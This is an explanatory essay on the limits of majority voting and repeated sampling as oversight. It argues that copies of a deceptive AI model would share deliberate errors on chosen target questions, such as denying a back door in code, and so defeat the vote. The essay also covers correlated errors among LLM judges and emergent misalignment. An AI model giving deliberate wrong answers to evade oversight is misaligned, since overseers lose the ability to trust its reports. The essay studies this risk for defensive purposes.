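# Why repeated sampling and voting do not protect against deliberate AI errors

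## Background: why overseers ask more than once

Repeated sampling and voting are ways to get a reliable answer from an unreliable source. An overseer asks an AI model the same question several times, or asks several models, and accepts the majority answer. This method suits random mistakes, because a random mistake in one answer is unlikely to recur in the next. But a model might also give a wrong answer on purpose, and it is far from clear that asking again helps in that case.

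An overseer is the person or system that decides whether to accept an AI's work, such as an engineer who approves changes to a program or an automatic filter that blocks some outputs. Redundancy means getting the same question answered, or the same work checked, more than once. In a majority vote, the overseer accepts the answer given in more than half of the responses.

### Work that people cannot fully check

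Overseers rely on redundancy because they can no longer read everything. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. It also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second instance of Astra, the company's model, to read what the first one produced. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of output to overwhelm human review long before AI produces work that experts could not understand.

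The habit has spread well beyond the AI companies. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents write. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey also found that review capacity is the top bottleneck, but its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so that finding deserves some caution.

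Scalable oversight is the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Some proposals split the work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a question too hard to grade directly. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes the known obstacle that a dishonest debater can sometimes easily produce an argument that its opponent cannot easily refute. The simplest approach is to ask again or have one model review another's work, and overseers can combine this with the other approaches. If an overseer splits a task into a hundred subquestions, an error in any one answer may spoil the result, so voting on each answer is a natural protection.

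### Several answers from one model

An overseer can most easily get a second opinion from another copy of the same model. Copies are running instances of a model that share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Developers can start as many copies as their hardware will hold. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how a team of 1,000 agents, all running an early version of that Anthropic model, reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so people can verify the result without trusting the agents. Most work can't be checked this way, so the overseer may have little evidence beyond the copies' opinions of one another.

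Identical copies of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt because the text is chosen partly at random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable option, so the model gives much the same text every time. Above zero, the draws vary, and one different word early on can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. Each run is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible answers to the prompt.

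Self-consistency uses this variation. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the user samples many separate chains of reasoning, typically at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0, and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, PaLM-540B (a Google model from 2022) was right 56.5% of the time with one chain and 74.4% of the time with a vote over 40. Adding chains beyond about 40 improved accuracy little. When a question has many possible answers, a model that is right only 30% of the time can still reach the right answer by vote if its wrong answers are spread across many alternatives.

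### What a vote gains

The size of the gain is easy to work out for a question with two possible answers. Suppose that three answerers each have probability p of being wrong, and that one's being wrong has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is wrong in two cases. Either exactly two answerers err, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3p²(1 − p), or all three err, which has probability p³. Adding these gives

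3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.1, this comes to 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, so three answerers who are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority only 2.8% of the time. Voting reduces the error rate by a larger factor when the answerers are more accurate, because the p² term dominates. For example, an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million.

For any odd number n of answerers, the chance of a wrong majority is the sum of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answerers err. With nine answerers and p = 0.1, the chance is about 0.09%, so using nine times as much computation reduces the chance of error more than a hundredfold.

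| Independent answerers | Each wrong 10% of the time | Each wrong 40% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

The trend reverses in the last column. When each answerer is more likely to be wrong than right, every added vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

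The general result behind these figures dates from 1785 and is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) states it for a vote between two alternatives, one of them better. Each voter independently picks the better one with the same probability, which is above one half. A larger odd number of voters is then always more likely to reach the right majority than a smaller one, and the probability approaches 1 as the number grows. The second part follows directly from the law of large numbers, which mathematicians of the time already knew, so Mossel credits Condorcet with the first. Condorcet used the result to argue that decisions improve as more people take part.

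The theorem assumes that each voter is right more often than wrong (competence) and that one voter's error does not make another's more likely (independence). Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, call independence perhaps the most difficult assumption to relax, and arguably the one that matters most in practice. They cite a 1989 result by Boland and colleagues showing that a single source that sways many voters can limit the group's accuracy, however large the group becomes. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, discusses safety claims about AI ensembles and warns that correlated errors and systematic biases can eliminate or even reverse the advantage of a majority vote.

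Votes can be dependent even when voters do not influence one another, and *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise. A secret ballot stops jurors from swaying one another, but they have all heard the same witness, and if that witness lied convincingly, they will tend to err together. Votes from copies of a model that never exchange messages are even less independent, because the copies share weights, training and usually the prompt.

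People who calculated for a living met this problem long before electronic machines. *Automatic Computation*, a study of Charles Babbage's calculating engines, recounts that in 1834 Dionysius Lardner counted more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes of mathematical tables. The usual protection was to have two or more people work out each number separately and to trust the figure when they agreed. Gaspard de Prony, who ran a vast French table-making project in the 1790s, found several times that three or more of his human computers, working separately, had returned the same wrong figure.

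A recent example comes from *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which uses an AI model to classify speakers in recordings of city council meetings. The same underlying model casts three votes, but with different example recordings or a different stretch of audio. The individual votes were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94.3% of the time. It was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single vote. The paper acknowledges that the votes are not independent but describes their correlation as weak, which is hard to reconcile with a 6.6-point shortfall.

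For a fixed model and question, repeated samples are independent, because the software makes a fresh random draw each time. But the model may lack competence on that particular question, meaning a better than even chance of being right. *Jury Theorems* describes this as a fundamental tension in the subject. Votes become independent only once one holds fixed everything the voters share, and there will almost inevitably be some such circumstances in which each voter is more likely wrong than right.

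*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote over K samples returns the model's most frequent answer, correct or not, with probability at least 1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2), where m is the number of possible answers and γ is the difference in probability between the most frequent answer and the runner-up. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, then m = 2 and γ = 0.2. A single sample has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote over 200 samples returns the wrong answer with probability above 98%.

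Voting can help one model much more than another with the same average error rate. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time on a long test. The first has a 10% chance of error each time it answers any question, so a majority vote of nine samples cuts its error rate to 0.09%. The second is always wrong on one question in ten and always right on the rest, so its error rate stays at 10% however many samples are taken. An overseer who knows only the average score for single answers cannot tell which model is in use.

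### Accidental and deliberate errors

How much voting helps therefore depends on where the errors come from. Suppose a visitor checks a street's name by comparing three printed copies of the same city map.

A blot of ink has changed the name on one of the three copies. The other two show it correctly, so the majority is right. The voting formula describes random, accidental errors like this one.

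Or suppose the surveyor misread the street sign. All three copies then carry the same wrong name, as does any rival map that relied on the same survey. The error is still accidental, but comparing the copies will never expose it because they all share it. Comparing them with a map from a separate survey might expose it.

The publisher may instead have known the right name and printed a false one. Map publishers have done this to catch plagiarists, since a rival who copies the map copies the false entry too. The 2002 A–Z map of Manchester, for example, labelled Dickinson Street "Philpott St". A deliberate error appears in every copy, as the surveyor's slip does. But surveyors slip where signs are hard to read or streets are confusing, while publishers put traps where they are useful, preferably where few readers will notice and quite possibly on streets that were easy to survey. A visitor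 who checks a hundred familiar streets and finds no errors therefore has good evidence that the surveyor was careful, but very little evidence that the map has no traps.

The same distinctions apply to AI models. An accidental error is a wrong answer the model did not intend, and it may be random or shared with other models. A deliberate error is a wrong answer the model gives because it serves one of the model's aims, although the model could have answered correctly. A target question is one that a deceptive model would choose to answer wrongly. For example, an overseer might ask whether a program written by another copy of the model contains a hidden back door. A deceptive model with an interest in keeping the back door could answer thousands of ordinary programming questions correctly and still answer "no" to this one.

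In the voting formula, p must then be the chance of a wrong answer on the target question, regardless of the model's average error rate elsewhere. If the model errs there 90% of the time, three copies return a wrong majority 97.2% of the time, compared with 2.8% when it errs 10% of the time. If it errs every time, p and 3p² − 2p³ are both 1, and even a thousand copies do no better than one. Deliberate errors would remove the benefit of voting in this way only to the extent that separate copies recognise the same target questions and settle on the same wrong answers.

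## How shared mistakes shrink a panel of voters

Models can unintentionally give the same wrong answer, perhaps because they learned a mistake from the same web pages or because the wording of a question misled them all. Nine honest votes can therefore carry much less information than nine independent ones, and the overseer can roughly estimate how much less with a short formula.

### Counting correlated votes

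Error correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how strongly two answerers tend to be wrong on the same questions. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when their errors always coincide. If each answerer is wrong with probability p, both are wrong with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.1, this is 1% when ρ = 0 and 4.6% when ρ = 0.4.

Now take a panel of k answerers, and count each wrong vote as 1 and each right vote as 0. The variance of a single vote, which measures how widely it swings around its average, is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of the k single variances, plus ρp(1 − p) for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different voters. Zhu (2018), in *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?*, works this out, and the result simplifies to

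kp(1 − p)[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the share of votes that are wrong. For m independent votes, that variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The statistician Leslie Kish set out this formula in 1965 for surveys, where ten people from one street give a pollster less information than ten people from ten towns. When ρ = 0, the effective number is k. When ρ = 1, the denominator equals k, so the whole panel counts as one vote however large it is. When ρ is between 0 and 1, the effective number approaches 1/ρ as k grows but never exceeds it.

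| Error correlation | 3 votes | 9 votes | 100 votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.46 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula also covers repeated samples from one model. Their errors are correlated across a test if the model is more likely to fail some questions than others, and ρ is the variance of the model's error rate across questions, divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 if the model is equally likely to fail every question. It is 1 if the model always fails some questions and always passes the rest, in which case a thousand samples count as one vote.

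Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number measures information and does not predict how often the majority will be right. They also warn that if the errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable.

### Failures with a common cause

Reliability engineers found the same limit in machines. They often install three pumps or sensors where one would do, but a flood or a shared design fault can disable all three at once. The simplest common-cause model assumes that a fixed share β (beta) of each component's failures comes from such events and the rest are independent. If a component fails with probability p, all the components fail together with probability βp, so adding spares cannot reduce the system's probability of failure below βp.

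Suppose three components each fail once in a thousand uses, and the system works as long as two of them do. If the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a million uses. If a tenth of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables all three, it fails about 102 times in a million. The common cause accounts for 100 of those failures, and adding more components would not prevent them. When failures are this rare, β and ρ are nearly equal.

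Causes can also be shared without being decisive. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model a committee in which each member's judgement of a case is partly common to all the members and partly its own. As the committee grows, the individual parts average out and the common part remains. If each member is right with probability a, and r is the correlation between their underlying judgements, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

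Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For members who are right 80% of the time and have r = 0.6, the limit is about 14%. Even an infinitely large committee would remove less than a third of a single member's errors.

### N-version programming

The best-known test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and accepts the majority output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* lists the Airbus A310 as an early use of separately written programs. The aircraft had two for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The case for N-version programming assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson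 doubted this, and pointed out that even in hardware an aircraft had crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

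If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The common faults appeared at both universities, so the students' shared classrooms do not explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

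One possible reason is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, and in a questionnaire the students named much the same parts as difficult. Knight and Leveson had tested only one application. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it fails to work.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages, using models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

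Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which two sounder programs can easily outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs were wrong on each of them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the share was below 30%.

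### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied Kish's formula to a panel of nine language models acting as judges. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

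The models were each wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391. The nine votes were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item.

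The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error patterns but independent votes. Kohli found that some items being harder for everyone explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. Two further sets of sentences gave 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and a test in which the models chose the better of two responses gave 1.99.

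By the same measure, ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. But this comparison favours people. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pooled answers of all 100 annotators, rather than following individuals, and the majority of those same answers served as the answer key. If most annotators made the same mistake, it became the correct answer in the key, so the human panel could hardly show the kind of error that matters most here.

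Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a larger contrast in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had a mean correlation of 0.77, which makes their three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from different questions, though, and some of the 0.77 is due to the events rather than the models, because a surprising event pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction.

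The correlation between judges' errors varies a good deal between panels. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five small models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The mean error correlation was only 0.21, and the ten votes were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking solutions to mathematics problems, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. The correlation between the underlying judgements of openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6. This corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.4 between their errors when each answer is scored as right or wrong, which is in line with Kohli's result. Li and Hai also sampled each model three times at a temperature of 0.7. The median correlation between samples from the same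 model was 1.00, and a vote over the three gained almost nothing.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

A vote can still pick the right answer when many voters are wrong, if their wrong answers are spread over different options, but in practice wrong answers tend to coincide. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. For one Google model and one from the company Writer, the wrong answers matched more than 99.8% of the time, although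 Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An overseer who chooses models from different companies may therefore get much less variety than expected.

Shared mistakes weakened the majority vote in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. Some of the failures shared a cause in the test itself. For example, two of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution whose text the models had not received.

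### Better models make more similar mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that this problem gets worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong, even after accounting for developer, architecture and size.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different metric, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). They start from the probability that two models would choose the same option if each drew an answer at random from its own distribution, and average it over the questions. They then work out how much agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy, and calculate

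(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A score of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models would. The score counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, whereas a correlation based only on whether each answer is right or wrong treats them as the same event. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

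The tests themselves may explain part of the trend. Once a model gets nearly everything right, many of its remaining "errors" may be questions where the official answer is wrong, and good models should agree on those. But Hossain and colleagues also found strongly correlated errors among recent models on a test where errors were common. They first tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, on a set of response pairs where the models were right 91–93% of the time. The error correlation was 0.56, which made their three votes worth only 1.41 independent votes. On a second set, about safety, their average accuracy was only 71% and the correlation was 0.60.

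### What variety recovers

An overseer can try to lower the correlation by using models from different developers. This made little difference in Kohli's panel, where the correlation was about 0.44 between two models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. For programs, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing models helped more than varying the programming language or the prompt, but still achieved less than half of the possible gain.

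Changing the prompt helps even less. When Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature to 0.5, the panel stayed between 2.15 and 2.17 effective votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the number to 1.94. Hossain and colleagues found that judges with different prompt styles were as correlated as judges with the same one. Adding a second version of one model, trained with a new random seed, gained just 0.11 effective votes.

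Mixing strong and weak models was the most effective change. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of voters from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel was right only 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strongest judges alone. On the safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Weak models bring more independent errors partly by making more errors, so the overseer has to check whether adding them helps on the task at hand.

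Kohli tried two other ways of counting votes. One gave more accurate judges more weight, and the other estimated each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. The best result closed 11% of the gap between the actual majority and a panel of independent voters. Li and Hai gained more by changing the number of approvals needed to accept an item, based on how serious a wrong acceptance was relative to a wrong rejection. This cut the total loss from errors by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of the reduction came from accounting for the seriousness of each error, and the rest from modelling the correlation. A stricter threshold reduces wrong acceptances but increases wrong rejections, so it makes better use of the votes without adding any information to them.

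None of these experiments gave the models a reason to answer wrongly, and there is no sign that any of the errors were deliberate. A panel of nine models was therefore worth only about two votes even without apparent deception, and a model that errs on purpose could reduce that number further.

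## Why a deliberate error repeats in every copy

Honest models share mistakes because they learned from similar material or find the same questions hard. Copies of a deceptive model would share a deliberate error because the tendency to err on certain questions is part of the model, so every copy has it. The copies would not have to communicate, or even know that an overseer is counting votes. But this argument rests on four premises, any of which could be false.

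### The argument in four premises

A model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible response, given the model's input. Suppose an overseer asks several copies of a deceptive model the same target question in the same words.

1. The copies share one policy.
2. The policy recognises the question as a target.
3. Having recognised the target, the policy selects a wrong answer.
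4. Random sampling changes the wording of the response but leaves the answer the same.

If all four conditions hold, every copy answers wrongly, and a vote of any size returns the wrong answer. The copies may still give different reasons for that answer. When asked whether a program contains a back door, one copy might vote "no" and write that it traced every input and found nothing, while another votes "no" and writes that the code follows standard practice.

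Voting can fail even when the premises hold imperfectly. In a single call (one request to the model), the chance of a deliberate error is the product of three chances: that the model recognises the target, that it then settles on a wrong answer, and that sampling leaves that answer in place. If each is 90% and applies independently to every call, a single copy errs 73% of the time and a majority of nine errs 93% of the time. If each is 75%, a single copy errs 42% of the time and the majority only 31%, and further votes reduce the risk towards zero. The difference depends on whether the product is above or below one half. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves more generally that a shared cause of error leaves a risk that no number of votes can remove if and only if that cause can push the voters below an even chance of being right.

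### What follows if a premise fails

Copies of a model share weights, so the same input gives them the same probabilities for each output. But a company may train one version of a model further for writing code and another for reviewing it, and the two versions then no longer share a policy. An overseer can also add models from other developers. Honest models can then win the vote if there are enough of them. On a panel of nine, five copies of a deceptive model outvote four honest models, so it is safer to count all copies of one model as a single voter.

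Two copies that share a policy might still have incompatible goals if each copy's goal refers to itself, such as keeping that particular copy running. This matters little when the overseer sends both the same question in the same words, because neither can tell from the input which copy it is.

If the model fails to recognise a target, it answers as well as it can, and voting works as it does on any other question. Recognition can depend on features of the prompt that have little to do with the question itself, and every copy given the same prompt sees the same features. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The paper reports tests of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers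 only 0.1% of the time under standard testing, but it misbehaved substantially on two of the eight test questions when the instructions at the start of the prompt concerned coding.

A deceptive model may also recognise a target and still answer correctly, perhaps because it expects the overseer to check. Or it may err only some of the time. Even with the coding prompt, the GPT-4o models misbehaved with low probability, so most answers in a set of samples would usually have been good. This is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, but those models had learned the behaviour from their training data, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing an aim. A model that had an aim and knew about a vote among nine copies would have little reason to err on 40% of calls, because it would lose the vote about three times in four and leave wrong answers on record each time.

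Sampling noise helps the overseer only if there is a lot of it. If each copy has a 95% chance of giving the wrong answer, a majority vote of nine copies will be wrong more than 99.99% of the time, because voting removes occasional right answers just as it normally removes occasional wrong ones. Current models can be very consistent. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models cast ballots for simulated voters, and Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for over 99% of the voters, while Llama did so for 84–90%.

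### Chance per call and chance per training run

So far we have assumed that the model is deceptive. An overseer usually does not know whether it is and can only estimate the probability. Suppose the probability of a bad answer to a target question, ε (epsilon), is 1%. How much a vote helps depends on where that 1% comes from.

The error rate ε might be a risk that arises separately in each call. For example, one unlucky word early in a response could lead the model into a harmful line of reasoning once in a hundred calls. A majority vote of three calls then fails with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, so with ε = 1%, the risk falls to about 0.03%. Some proposals for building reliable systems out of many AI calls assume failures of this kind.

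The risk might instead arise once, during training. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose the developer's method produces a deceptive model one time in a hundred. The overseer receives one model from one training run, so its copies are either all honest or all deceptive. If the model is deceptive, every copy votes for the wrong answer on a target question. The risk of a wrong majority is therefore ε × 1 = 1%, whether there are three votes, nine or a thousand.

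A realistic overseer faces accidental errors as well. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of nine AI workers that fits this case. With probability q, a shared failure strikes and each worker errs with probability r. Otherwise each errs with probability p. Given the state, the errors are independent. If H(x) is the chance of a wrong majority when each vote is wrong with probability x, the overall risk is

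(1 − q)H(p) + qH(r).

If q = 1% and r = 1, a training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that always errs on target questions. In the last column of the table, the honest model errs by accident 10% of the time.

| Votes | 1% risk in each call | 1% risk in the training run | 1% risk in the training run, plus 10% accidental error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 1% | 3.8% |
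| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 1.8% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, voting removes nearly all the accidental errors but none of the deliberate ones. The overseer sees the error rate drop from 10.9% to 1.1% and could easily take this as proof that voting works, even though deception makes up more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

Arranging the copies differently does not help. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* also considers a hierarchy in which three leads each take a majority of three workers and then vote among themselves. If each worker errs independently 10% of the time, the hierarchy is wrong 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.09% for a direct vote of all nine workers. If every worker errs, both methods are always wrong.

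An overseer who wants the smaller risk of 3ε² could try using three separately trained models. This works only if deception in one training run is independent of deception in the others. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats this as an open question about how training works. If training is highly path-dependent, small chance differences can lead separate runs to very different models, and ε is roughly the fraction of runs that produce a deceptive one. If training is not highly path-dependent, runs that use the same method produce similar models. The 1% would then mostly reflect uncertainty about whether the method produces deception at all, and the three models would tend to be either all deceptive or all not.

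*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives a small piece of evidence. The researchers trained five versions of each model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, and scored how harmful their responses were. The seed mattered most for a small Llama model, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But the training made every model substantially more harmful than the one it started from, and the seed affected only the size of the increase. Harmful responses from small models are very different from deception by advanced ones, so this result provides little evidence about the true value of ε. It does suggest that an overseer should not treat a second run of the same method as an independent draw.

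### What "perfectly correlated" means

If the overseer knows that the model is deceptive and that the question is a target, each copy errs with probability 1. The variance p(1 − p) is then zero, so the correlation ρ is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, although it is natural to call the errors perfectly correlated. The errors are technically independent, as they are for any fixed model and question, and Condorcet's theorem fails because the voters lack competence.

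*A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) uses a related measure that has the same gap. It defines a voter's effect as the difference between one side's chance of winning when the voter supports that side and its chance when the voter does not. The effect is undefined if the voter is certain to vote one way, because one of the two situations never occurs.

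Correlation appears once the overseer is unsure which model training has produced. Take a 1% chance that the model is deceptive, and ignore accidental errors. On a target question, two copies are both wrong with probability 1%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. The correlation is

ρ = (0.01 − 0.0001) / (0.01 × 0.99) = 1.

Before seeing any answers, the overseer thinks each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the overseer learns that one copy is wrong, they should raise that estimate to 100% for all the others.

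Häggström and colleagues show that changing how votes are counted does little when all voters make the same choice. If they all choose the better candidate together with probability p, and the worse one together otherwise, the better candidate wins with probability p, however many voters there are and whether the vote is weighted or a simple majority. With three or more voters, no single voter can change the result by switching sides. They attribute the problem to the quality of the voters' information, since the counting loses none of that information.

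Correlation also appears if the overseer knows that the model is deceptive but cannot tell which questions are targets. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a software engineering model of this by Eckhardt and Lee, in which θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Because θ(x) is generally higher for some inputs than for others, programs tend to fail on the same inputs even if they fail independently on each input. The same is true of repeated samples from one model.

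For copies of a deceptive model, θ(x) is 1 on target questions. Suppose that 1% of questions are targets, and that on the rest each copy has an independent 2% chance of an accidental error. The average error rate is then 2.98% and the correlation is about 0.33, so by Kish's formula nine votes are worth about 2.5 independent ones. That figure is reasonable for a question picked at random, but on a target question every vote after the first adds no information. If the overseer's test contains no targets, the measured correlation is 0 and the nine copies look fully independent.

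### Why average accuracy says little about target questions

Overseers usually judge a model by its average error rate on a test. *Jury Theorems* points out that a voter's general competence is an average of its competence in different circumstances, weighted by how often those circumstances occur. Rare circumstances hardly affect the average. If one question in 100,000 is a target, a model that always errs on targets adds 0.001 percentage points to its error rate. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen questions has a 90% chance of containing no targets.

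The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code would have looked sound on a test like this. Its record under standard prompts was near-perfect, and *Conditional misalignment* found no meaningful drop in its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The same weighting limits the accuracy of large votes. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which each has a 50% chance of being right. If a deceptive model deliberately gets 1% of questions wrong and is reliable on the others, accuracy approaches 99%. The questions it gets wrong may well be the ones that matter most to the overseer.

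Voting can even raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on target questions. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) shows that adding votes raises accuracy on queries a model finds easy and lowers it on those it finds hard, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Target questions behave like hard ones, even if the model could easily answer them correctly. Suppose a model errs on 10% of calls on ordinary questions and 60% of calls on targets, and 1% of questions are targets. Going from a single call to nine votes lowers the average error rate from 10.5% to 0.8% but raises the error rate on target questions from 60% to 73%.

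### Choosing the same wrong answer

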